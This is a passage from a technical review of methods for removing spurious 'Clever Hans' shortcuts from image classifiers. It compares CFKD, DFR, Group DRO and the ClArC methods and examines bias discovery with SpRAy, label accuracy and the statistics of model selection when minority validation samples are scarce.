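Several design choices probably favoured CFKD over its competitors. The most important is that a network trained on balanced data took the place of a human expert as CFKD's teacher. This network had learned from far more counterexamples than the other methods, which had only eight per minority group. Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could also classify minority samples accurately, which is reasonable for smiles and hair colour but uncertain for altered tissue images. Anyone with the balanced data could use the teacher network itself and skip the correction.

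Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, argue that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels. Those labels help a lot, and practitioners rarely have them. But they only identify which of the 1,000 images are counterexamples, whereas CFKD's teacher classifies new images in the groups where data are scarce.

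One of their experiments suggests that the teacher does more than remove a known bias. When they set the correlation between feature and class to zero, leaving no planted bias to correct, CFKD still improved the model. They suggest that the teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown spurious features, and it may also have passed on a better grasp of the task in general. RR-ClArC improved the model by a similar amount, but only after an extensive search for good settings.

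They also compared teachers on Squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6. A human teacher improved the model, though less than the network teacher did, and a teacher that answered at random reduced the model to chance. The human result is encouraging, but the task is easy for people because anyone can see whether a square is dark or bright. In a separate control, they added images from the same generative model without a teacher. This raised AGA by 3.8 points on Squares and 11.8 on Smiling and had no effect on the other three datasets, so extra images alone cannot explain CFKD's gains.

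Delzer and Bender had DFR reuse training images because holding some out would have weakened the shared starting model, and giving DFR additional images would have been unfair to the other methods. DFR therefore retrained the last layer on images that the network had usually memorised. The loss on them was already close to zero, so the weights barely changed. On Follicles, however, the network classified only 81.6 per cent of these images correctly before the correction, and DFR gained 10.2 points, its best result.

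Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but here the researchers applied it to an already trained one so that every method would start from the same network. Like DFR, it had little to correct because the network already fit its minority images. Unlike DFR, it could change all the layers, and it beat DFR in five of the nine tests. The researchers did not also train a model from scratch with Group DRO, so it is unknown how much starting from a trained network hurt its results.

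Tuning gave some advantages to CFKD and others to P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The two ClArC methods were tuned extensively, while CFKD mostly ran with its defaults because generating the images takes so long. But the ClArC tuning relied on validation sets with two images per minority group, whereas CFKD used its teacher to decide when to stop training. CFKD's defaults also came from its developers' own code.

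Delzer and Bender, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, were among those developers. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and the Follicles images. This does not invalidate the results, and they published their code and reported CFKD's failure on Camelyon17. But they knew CFKD better than the other methods and tested it on datasets they had helped to build. An independent group might have found better settings for the other methods or worse ones for CFKD.

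### The 2025 and October 2026 studies

The 2026 comparison calls itself a reproducibility study, but it does not independently reproduce the results for CFKD. The 2025 paper tested the same five methods on Follicles and the symmetric versions of the other datasets, and its five CFKD scores are identical to those of 2026. The scores for Group DRO and P-ClArC are also identical, and RR-ClArC differs only on Squares, by one point. DFR's scores changed considerably (AGA in per cent):

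| | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 2025 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Uncorrected, 2026 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 72.5 |
| DFR, 2025 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| DFR, 2026 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 |
| CFKD, both | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

On four of the five datasets, DFR's score changed by 4 to 10 points. These changes may come from the choice of images for retraining or from chance, but they are larger than many of the differences between methods. With the 2025 figure, CFKD's lead over DFR on Blond is 1.6 points instead of 6.0. CFKD's gain on Follicles is 18.0 points with the 2025 baseline and 11.4 with the 2026 one.

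*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) reused the protocol, again with a network as the teacher. It measured the share of the gap to 100 per cent AGA that each correction closed, and repeated some experiments with different random starting points. On Squares, the original version of CFKD closed 90.6 per cent of the gap on average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Delzer and Bender's symmetric result corresponds to 88.8 per cent, so CFKD's success on Squares is repeatable, at least by its own developers. On Blond, the original version closed 23.4 per cent in a single run, exactly the share that the earlier scores imply, so it may be the same run.

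For Camelyon17, the October study removed every counterexample from the training data, so the other four methods could not be used. CFKD closed 22.2 per cent of the gap in a single run, compared with 52 per cent in the earlier symmetric test, where each minority group had eight training images. CFKD can therefore work without counterexamples, but it seems to benefit from a few.

The October study also shows that single runs can be misleading. In 2025, Bender and colleagues had replaced SCE, CFKD's search method for counterfactuals, with three others. Two of them, ACE and DiME, gave no improvement on Squares, and none of the three helped on Camelyon17. When the researchers repeated the Squares test over four runs in 2026, DiME closed 69.1 per cent of the gap on average. ACE closed 38.8 per cent, with an equally large standard deviation. CFKD's performance therefore depends on how the images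 are generated, but one run per dataset is not enough to measure how much. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per dataset version, and a different draw of eight minority images might have changed the ranking.

DiDAE, the new search method in the October study, edits images along directions in a large pretrained network. It closed 35.5 per cent of the gap on Blond, more than SCE, but only 77.0 per cent on Squares. With DiDAE, a teacher can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. On Squares, judging directions worked as well as the network's image-by-image answers. On Blond, it reduced the share of the gap closed from 32.7 to 20.9 per cent in runs with the same random starting point, so part of CFKD's success there depended on the teacher judging every image.

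DiDAE's main advantage is speed. SCE generates about 0.02 images per second on an A100, a processor widely used for AI. At that rate, the 4,000 images that Delzer and Bender's procedure requires would take about 55 hours. Their fine-tuning for P-ClArC usually took one to two minutes, and their longest Group DRO run took less than two hours.

### How far the results extend

Delzer and Bender tested one architecture, a small network trained from scratch on about a thousand images, but practitioners often start from a pretrained one. The 2025 paper includes a test of UNI, a network pretrained on pathology images. On symmetric Camelyon17, a simple classifier on top of UNI's unchanged features had an AGA of 70.6 per cent before correction, compared with 55.3 for ResNet-18. DFR raised UNI's result to 73.6 and CFKD raised it to 75.2, so CFKD led DFR by 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 in the paper's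 ResNet-18 test.

All the tasks had two classes. With the eight classes of ISIC2019, CFKD would have seven possible target classes for each image, and Delzer and Bender warn that generating enough counterfactuals could become infeasible. Each dataset also had only one designated spurious feature, so the study did not test whether CFKD can correct several at once.

The researchers chose the strength of the bias in every dataset except Follicles, and they made it much stronger than in Bissoto and colleagues' skin photographs. Follicles is the most realistic of the five datasets, and all the methods improved results on it, by 4.1 to 11.4 points. Their ranking on Follicles is uncertain because the test set has only about 150 images. If its groups have the same proportions as the full dataset, the smallest contains about 12 images, so a single image in that group changes AGA by 2 points, which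 is more than CFKD's 1.2-point lead over DFR.

The October study adds a harder case, photographs of crocodiles and lizards from NICO++, in which the spurious feature is the animal's whole surroundings. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD with DiDAE did best but closed only 16.3 per cent of the gap, raising AGA from about 57 to 64 per cent. RR-ClArC closed 10.7 per cent, Group DRO closed 5.4 per cent, DFR closed none of it, and P-ClArC made the model slightly worse.

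## Finding the bias and labelling the samples that carry it

In their main comparison, Delzer and Bender gave every method except CFKD the true group labels. A practitioner must first discover which spurious feature the model relies on, and then label the images that carry it. Labelling can be laborious but straightforward, as it was for Bissoto and colleagues' skin photographs. Discovery is harder because the practitioner doesn't know what to look for. Delzer and Bender therefore ran their comparison again with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method that helps with both tasks.

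### Clustering the explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in the study that uncovered the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Instead of examining heatmaps one by one, the user sorts them into groups of similar ones:

1. Compute an attribution map h_i for every image i of one class. If the classes are mixed, the clusters may simply reflect the classes.
2. Build a similarity graph. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, and give each link the weight s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a weight of 0.
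3. Embed the graph. Put the weights in a matrix S and each map's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply a few coordinates for each map.
4. Cluster the maps by these coordinates, either with an algorithm such as k-means or by plotting them and outlining the clusters by hand.
5. Have a person examine each cluster and decide whether the model relies on a valid feature there or a spurious one. Every image in a spurious cluster then gets the artifact label.

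The embedding makes groups easier to see. If the maps formed two groups with no links between them, L would have two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, and these would give every map in a group the same coordinates. With a few weak links between the groups, each group still forms a tight cluster.

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works best when the artifact is always in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to melanoma images. The images with a planted black circle formed a cluster, but those with rulers, which can lie anywhere in the image, were scattered across the plot. The ruler images formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevance scores from a later layer of the network, where position matters less. A timestamp planted in a fixed corner for a test is therefore easier to find than many natural artifacts.

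### How accurate the labels were

Delzer and Bender obtained nearly perfect labels for Squares, but not for the more complex datasets. The table shows the minority groups with ten images each, counting training and validation images together. The last column is calculated from the percentages they report.

| Dataset and class | Images SpRAy placed in the minority group | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 |
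| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright squares | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 11 | 9 |

On symmetric Smiling, only 20 and 58 per cent of the images that SpRAy assigned to the two minority groups belonged there. Even 20 per cent is far better than chance, since 30 images drawn at random from the 500 non-smiling ones would include fewer than one minority image on average. But SpRAy missed four of the ten non-smiling minority images and wrongly included 24 majority images. Overall accuracy hides these errors, since SpRAy still labelled 94.4 per cent of the non-smiling images correctly. Assigning all of them to the majority group would have scored 98 per cent.

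The researchers found no usable labels for either version of Blond, for asymmetric Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. They had expected better results on Smiling, because the original SpRAy study used a watermark as a showcase example. In that study the watermark was either present or absent, whereas in Smiling only its opacity varies.

Some clusters formed around features the researchers had not intended to test. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric dataset all of these happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped these images together instead of separating the two hospitals' tints. In Blond, it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. SpRAy groups maps that resemble each other, whatever the reason. A handful of images with the same black bar probably produce more consistent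 maps than ten varied images from a minority group.

These clusters may reflect natural biases that the model had learned, rather than errors. The black bar was associated with the healthy class in this sample, and the background may have been correlated with hair colour. The researchers had no labels with which to check whether the model had learned these biases.

Even the successful labels depended on information that a practitioner would lack. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers tried different layers and settings and, in many plots, outlined the clusters by hand. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last two layers worked best for most other datasets. Clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to clear clusters. The researchers knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could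 get the same labels.

### What imperfect labels do to the correction

This table gives AGA with SpRAy labels, in per cent. The number in brackets is the difference in percentage points from the result with true labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (0.0) | 64.2 (+2.9) | 76.1 (−2.5) | 86.8 (+7.2) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (−5.1) | 76.8 (−0.3) | 76.2 (−9.0) | 90.4 (−2.0) |
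| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (−3.5) | 59.6 (+3.3) | 64.6 (−1.3) | 57.0 (−11.7) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (−4.3) | 77.0 (−4.0) | 76.5 (−5.0) | 75.8 (+0.7) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (−6.6) | 73.5 (−5.7) | 78.3 (+1.7) | 68.8 (−11.0) |

Fourteen of the 20 scores fell. The largest drop was 11.7 points, from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent, for RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling. On Follicles, RR-ClArC ended up below the uncorrected model's 72.5 per cent.

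Five scores rose, more likely because of chance in choosing the final model than because wrong labels help. The validation set had only two images from each minority group. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points even though the SpRAy labels differed from the true ones for only 3 of 1,000 images. The losses are uncertain for the same reason. P-ClArC lost 9.0 points on asymmetric Squares, where about 99 per cent of the labels were right.

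RR-ClArC's drop in performance on symmetric Smiling also came mainly from the validation labels. Among the 20 candidate models with the highest validation scores, one would have done about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels. The CAV was therefore still usable despite the wrongly labelled training images, but the wrong validation labels led the researchers to choose a worse model.

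The table leaves out the four dataset versions for which the search failed. A practitioner would have no labels to correct with in those cases, so a fairer average counts each as a gain of zero. RR-ClArC's average gain over all nine versions then falls from 14.3 points with true labels to 6.7. P-ClArC's falls from 10.6 to 5.9, Group DRO's from 6.6 to 3.6 and DFR's from 4.2 to 1.1. CFKD uses no group labels, so its gain stays at 19.4 points.

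### Ranking images by a concept direction

Once someone has found a few images with the artifact, there is another way to find the rest. Pahde and colleagues train a CAV, h, on these first examples and give every other image x the score

s(x) = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the image's activations at the chosen layer. A person inspects the images with the highest scores, corrects their labels and trains the CAV again. The cycle repeats until the labels stop changing. A classifier CAV suits this task better than a pattern CAV.

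The researchers measured the ranking by average precision (AP). For each true example, they calculated the share of true examples in the list down to that point, then averaged these shares. If three images have rulers and rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.87. The table gives AP on test images for the best of four layers in VGG16 and ResNet50, and for the last layer of a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

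| Artifact | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid (natural) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ruler (natural) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker in chest X-rays (natural) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Brightness (planted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Natural artifacts were not consistently harder to retrieve than planted ones. Band-aids and rulers were retrieved about as well as the black circle and the timestamp, though pacemakers were hard to retrieve with the vision transformer. Retrieval also depended heavily on the choice of layer. For pacemakers in VGG16, AP ranged from 0.16 at the earliest layer tested to 0.87 at a later one.

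When few samples contain an artifact, AUC can make a ranking look better than it is. The timestamp ranking from the last convolutional layer of VGG16 had an AUC of 0.98 but an AP of only 0.43, so someone working down the list would have had to reject many clean images.

The rankings also revealed errors in the existing labels. Some high-scoring images with no artifact label contained a ruler, a pacemaker or a barely visible ink mark. AP counts such images as mistakes, so the true AP for these artifacts is probably somewhat higher.

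These results apply to the ranking step, for which the researchers trained the CAVs on existing artifact labels. They do not measure how many rounds of inspection a user would need starting from, say, five images. If those five all show the same kind of ruler, the CAV may miss other kinds.

A common way to find the first examples is to look for outliers, meaning images or neurons that behave unlike the rest. This can fail when the artifact dominates. Pahde and colleagues planted a burst of constant signal in half the heart recordings of one class. SpRAy grouped the affected recordings into a coherent cluster, but the cluster was not an outlier because relying on the burst was normal for that class. Images of the digestive tract that contained insertion tubes, a natural artifact, also formed a cluster but were not outliers.

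Other tools did reveal the burst. Some neurons that responded to it stood out from the rest, and PCX, which summarises a class by a few typical patterns of relevance, produced one pattern for the burst that covered half the recordings. Searching for outlying neurons failed on brightened X-rays, which SpRAy isolated easily. The researchers found every artifact with at least one tool, but they knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it. An outlier can also be a valid strategy that the model rarely uses, so only someone with medical knowledge can decide which clusters are spurious.

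### Whether people notice a feature they do not suspect

All these tools rely on a person recognising a problem in an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check the resulting models, they added the signal to clean images that a model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as spurious if this switched more than 85 per cent of its answers to the affected class, and as normal if no signal switched more than 10 per cent.

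They compared attribution maps with two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class output responds to a concept the user has chosen, and influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

When the tag was in the image, attribution maps highlighted it, often even when the model ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. On the dog photographs, four attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the spurious model and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the normal one. A user therefore could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

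In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
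|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model. Explanations did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave it a negative rating. This fits how TCAV works, since the user has to name a concept before testing it.

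Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal models on clean images, to imitate a user who never sees the artifact, and concluded that the maps would not alert such a user. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that this similarity score is hard to interpret. In a simple test with artificial heatmaps, the score was 0.991 for ideal explanations and 0.996 for pure noise, so it barely distinguished the two.

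They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and computed explanations for all of them. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on those of the other 60, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It classified 99 to 100 per cent of the heatmaps correctly on 3dshapes, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 72 to 83 per cent on dSprites, a set of plain two-dimensional shapes. On 3dshapes, its accuracy was still at least 98 per cent for clean images from unaffected classes, whose heatmaps showed nothing visibly suspicious.

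The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that people fail to notice. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same artifact it had to detect, so the bias was unknown to the user only in a limited sense. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes and test it on models that rely on noise.

Neither study tested SpRAy, which would solve part of the problem. It clusters the heatmaps of a whole dataset, so finding the artifact does not depend on the user happening to pick an image that contains it. The user still has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common, and a blurred background is much harder to recognise than a copyright tag.

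### Testing discovery along with correction

If a method is claimed to find biases as well as remove them, it must be tested by people who don't know which biases the model has, how many there are or whether there are any. Some of the test models should have no bias, because attribution maps can highlight a tag that a model ignores. Researchers can then count false alarms as well as missed biases.

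Planted artifacts are still useful here if the experimenters vary their position and frequency. A mark in a fixed corner favours heatmap clustering, and a search for outliers can miss an artifact that appears in half of a class. When the search finds an artifact that nobody planted, such as the black bar, the experimenters should remove it from the images and check whether the model's predictions change. Otherwise they may count a real discovery as an error.

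The useful measures of label quality are how many members of each minority group the search found and how many other images it included by mistake. The correction should then use these labels for both training and validation. If the search fails on a dataset, the average should still include that dataset, counted as uncorrected.

Reports of such a test should also state how many settings the searchers tried and how many images they inspected. A simple baseline is to inspect the same number of images in random order. If 5 per cent of the images have a ruler, 100 random images will contain about five, so a ranking is worth the effort only if its first 100 images contain many more.

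## Tuning and selecting a model when counterexamples are few

Every correction method has settings to choose, such as the layer for a CAV, the weight of a penalty or the number of training passes. Researchers usually train one model for each combination of settings and keep the one that scores highest on the validation set. A published score therefore depends on how many combinations they tried and the samples in the validation set, as well as on the method.

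### Tuning with ample minority samples

Tuning and selecting a model is much easier on the standard benchmarks than in practice. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) list the group sizes in *SAGE*. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the training images but 11 per cent of the validation images, so researchers have 133 of them to tune on. In CelebA, the proportions are nearly the same in both sets, but the dataset is so large that the validation set still contains 182 blond men, the smallest group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* used group labels to choose the final version of every method in its comparison, including methods designed to train without those labels.

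Some methods do worse than ordinary training when they are tuned without group labels. Luo and colleagues cite CelebA results for JTT and LfF, which both use a helper model. Without the labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.1 to 40.6 per cent and LfF's from 77.2 to 24.4, compared with 44.6 for ordinary training.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports the same pattern and describes a simple baseline that earlier researchers had overlooked. The baseline trains a model on the labelled validation samples to recognise the spurious feature, uses that model to label the training set, and runs Group DRO with those labels. It beat all the earlier methods, by 4.8 per cent on average. A method that needs a thousand or more group labels for tuning should therefore be compared with methods that train on the same labels.

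The obvious substitute is overall validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this metric favours biased models. If the validation set has the same bias as the training set, using the shortcut raises accuracy. Overall accuracy can also dip while a model unlearns the shortcut, because the model temporarily misclassifies more majority samples. A rule that stops training when accuracy falls may therefore stop it too early.

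They measured the effect on Waterbirds, after weighting the validation samples to match the training set's proportions. Besides JTT and LfF, they tested MaskTune, which hides the image regions a trained model relies on most and then trains it further. The table gives WGA in per cent. The last column, calculated from the ratios they report, is an upper limit because finding the best setting required the test set.

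| Method | Setting with the highest validation accuracy | Average over all settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9 | 27.2 | about 46 |
| JTT | 44.5 | 49.6 | about 60 |
| LfF | 51.1 | 51.7 | about 68 |
| MaskTune | 35.7 | 46.8 | about 54 |

For JTT and MaskTune, choosing settings by validation accuracy was clearly worse than choosing them at random. All three methods had settings that beat ordinary training by a wide margin, but they weren't chosen when selecting by validation accuracy.

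### What two validation images can show

Group labels help little if the validation set has hardly any minority samples. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images per minority group in every dataset except Follicles, so the measured accuracy of such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Misclassifying one of these images lowers AGA by 12.5 points, compared with about 0.26 points for a majority-group image in the symmetric datasets.

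A model that classifies half of all minority samples correctly has a probability of 0.5², or 0.25, of getting two minority images right. If someone tries 20 settings and each produces an independent model of this kind, the probability that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 per cent. With two minority groups and two images from each, a model has to get four images right, and the probability is 72 per cent for 20 settings and 99.8 per cent for 100. The true probabilities are lower because real models are not independent. They start from the same network and tend to fail on the same difficult images.

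A good model can also be hard to distinguish from lucky ones. Suppose one of the 20 models classifies 90 per cent of minority samples correctly and the other 19 classify 50 per cent correctly. The good model has a 0.81 probability of getting both validation images right, but on average almost five of the others will too. Choosing at random among the models with a perfect score therefore selects the good one only about 16 per cent of the time.

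To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs roughly

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

samples. At p = 0.5, which requires the most, a margin of 10 points takes about 96 samples and a margin of 5 points about 384. If the minority group makes up 1 per cent of the data, that means 9,600 or 38,400 validation images. CelebA's 182 blond men give a margin of about 7 points.

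Measured WGA also tends to be too low when groups are small, because it is the lowest of several estimates and the lowest is often one that chance has pushed down. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of four groups, its measured WGA will average about 72 per cent with 25 images per group and 51 per cent with two. This bias can reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with true accuracies of 75, 95, 95 and 95 per cent has a lower true WGA than the first, but with 25 images per group its measured WGA is higher, averaging about 75 per cent, because the three strong groups rarely come out lowest.

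Selection pushes scores in the opposite direction, since the highest of many validation scores is usually partly due to luck. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) makes this point about models that estimate how much a treatment helps different people. If researchers measure the remaining bias on the data they used to tune the correction, it looks smaller than it is. Scoring the chosen model on independent data removes this error but does not make the model a better choice.

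### Selection failures in the five-method comparison

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, P-ClArC consistently scored higher on validation data than on test data. On Squares, choosing by validation score still selected the best layer. On asymmetric Blond, validation AGA was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test AGA was highest with it after layer 6. Choosing by the average loss in each group instead of the average accuracy made no substantial difference in early trials.

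On Follicles with true labels, the selected P-ClArC model used a classifier CAV and scored 76.6 per cent on the test set. With a pattern CAV and otherwise identical settings, it scored 81.1 per cent, which would have moved P-ClArC from last place to third among the five methods. But this better variant was identified from the test results, and the test set is small, so chance may account for part of the difference.

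RR-ClArC has more settings than P-ClArC and is more sensitive to them. Its penalty weight alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million, and settings that worked on the symmetric version of a dataset could fail on the asymmetric one. Among the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores on symmetric Squares, test scores broadly tracked validation scores. On Follicles with true labels, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test set, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. The model with the highest validation score still did best on the test set.

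With automatic labels on Follicles, the validation scores had no meaningful relation to the test scores, and model selection was close to random. The labels may have captured a spurious feature other than follicle size, the intended one, although the clusters they came from seemed to differ roughly by size.

Group DRO and DFR were steadier, which Delzer and Bender attribute to these methods having fewer settings. They tried five values of one setting for Group DRO and used fixed settings for DFR. A full grid for P-ClArC has 156 combinations: 13 positions for the projection, two classes, two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarising the activations. Suppose each combination gave an independent model that was right on half the minority samples. The chance that at least one model would get all four minority images right is 28 per cent with five models and almost 100 per cent with 156.

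The number of settings is probably only part of the explanation. Replacing true labels with automatic ones moved AGA up or down by an average of 3.2 points for Group DRO, 3.9 for DFR, 3.9 for P-ClArC and 6.5 for RR-ClArC. P-ClArC was as steady as DFR despite its many settings, which suggests that RR-ClArC's sensitivity matters more than the size of its grid. A method can also be steady because it hardly changes the model, which was often true of DFR.

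### Selecting without group labels

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces group labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. The selection score is

(1/K²) Σ_y Σ_b acc(S_yb)

where K is the number of classes, S_yb contains the validation samples of class y that the biased classifier assigns to class b, and acc is the new model's accuracy on them. If the biased classifier relies on rulers, the malignant lesions it calls benign are mostly those without a ruler, so they approximate a minority group.

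This saves labelling but adds no minority samples. On symmetric Squares, Delzer and Bender's figures imply that the uncorrected model misclassified five of the 200 validation images, including all four minority images. Used as the biased classifier, it would have identified the minority groups almost perfectly, but half of the score would still have depended on those five images.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* uses another substitute. A model learns to divide the data so that a classifier trained on one part does badly on the other, and the selection score is the WGA over the resulting groups. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) keeps the labels but needs them only for a randomly drawn validation set, which will contain few minority samples if the minority group is rare.

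Even a validation set without group labels can contain information about the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, which uses a reference set to weight training samples. With about 60 reference examples, it reached a WGA of 89.8 per cent on Waterbirds. One version ignores group labels and selects by average validation accuracy, which according to the paper can work well if the validation data resemble the test data. The two sets are similar in Waterbirds because its designers balanced the backgrounds within each class in both. A random sample from a biased collection would not have this balance.

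Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), a method that adds no settings to tune. It records the loss on every sample throughout ordinary training and splits each class into two clusters by loss history. It then repeats samples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new model on the resulting data.

On Waterbirds, TAB reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.9 per cent, higher than JTT, LfF or MaskTune when the researchers chose those methods' settings by validation accuracy. With their best settings, JTT and LfF would have outperformed TAB, reaching about 60 and 68 per cent, so TAB is most useful to someone who cannot tune. On a reduced version of CelebA, TAB raised worst-group accuracy only from 34.8 to 40.0 per cent.

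### Synthetic images and a teacher's judgements

Another approach is to generate the missing samples. SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, clusters the training images of each class using CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. It fine-tunes an image generator on these clusters, merges clusters that are nearly the same, and generates an equal number of images for each. The researchers call the result a validation set, but they use it to retrain the last layer, as in DFR. Their experiments do not show whether it would help in choosing settings.

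The table gives WGA in per cent. The last column shows the results for three sizes of synthetic set, from smallest to largest.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained on real balanced images | Last layer retrained on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2 | 89.7 | 84.1 / 88.6 / 85.9 |
| CelebA | 44.6 | 62.8 | 80.2 / 82.6 / 79.5 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 69.5 | 62.6 / 68.5 / 73.4 |

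Synthetic images improved on ordinary training in eight of the nine cases. Their large advantage over real images on CelebA is misleading, because the real-image baseline left out the repeated sampling and regularisation used in standard DFR. With both, DFR reaches 88.3 per cent in the paper's main comparison. The full version of SAGE, which also adds synthetic images to the training data, scored 89.5 per cent on Waterbirds, 85.7 on CelebA and 79.1 on MetaShift.

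Someone without group labels would still need a way to choose the size of the synthetic set, which changed WGA by up to 10.8 points on MetaShift. SAGE also assumes that the spurious feature is prominent enough to shape the clusters, which is probably true of a water background but may not be true of the traces left by a scanner.

CFKD's feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed, also provides more data for selection. With four counterfactuals per image, Delzer and Bender's 200 validation images yield 800 judgements. The margin of error would be at most 3.5 points if the judgements were independent. Because judgements on the same image may be correlated, it could be as high as 7 points, which is still far smaller than the margin with two minority images.

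Feedback accuracy measures accuracy on minority groups only indirectly. Bender and colleagues proposed it without testing how closely it follows test accuracy. A biased model could score high if the image generator cannot alter the spurious feature, because the counterfactuals would then change only valid features. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the model selected by feedback accuracy was no better than the uncorrected one.

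Comparing candidate models is also slow, because counterfactuals depend on the model and each candidate needs new ones. At SCE's speed of about 0.02 images per second, 800 images take 11 hours, so comparing 20 settings would take more than nine days.

### Tuning budgets and the spread of results

When one method is tuned over 156 settings and another over five, their selected scores are hard to compare. A fairer design gives each method the same budget, for example 20 settings drawn at random from ranges stated in advance. The budget should also cover computing time, because some settings take longer to run than others. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' test on coloured digits, the full search for JTT took 14.8 times as long as a single run of TAB.

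Three scores are worth reporting for each method: the average over all settings, the score of the selected model, and the best test score of any setting. The average indicates what a user who cannot tune the method could expect. A large gap between the selected model's score and the best score suggests that the weakness is in model selection rather than in the correction itself. The best score should not be used to rank methods, because it is chosen using the test set.

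The spread of results within each group also matters. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that results on CelebA varied widely for blond men and much less for the other groups. On digits with several planted biases, the methods worked only with certain settings.

Researchers should report every random seed they ran. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) gives one CelebA result over the "three best seeds". If someone ran ten seeds and the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best three would average about 3 points above the true mean.

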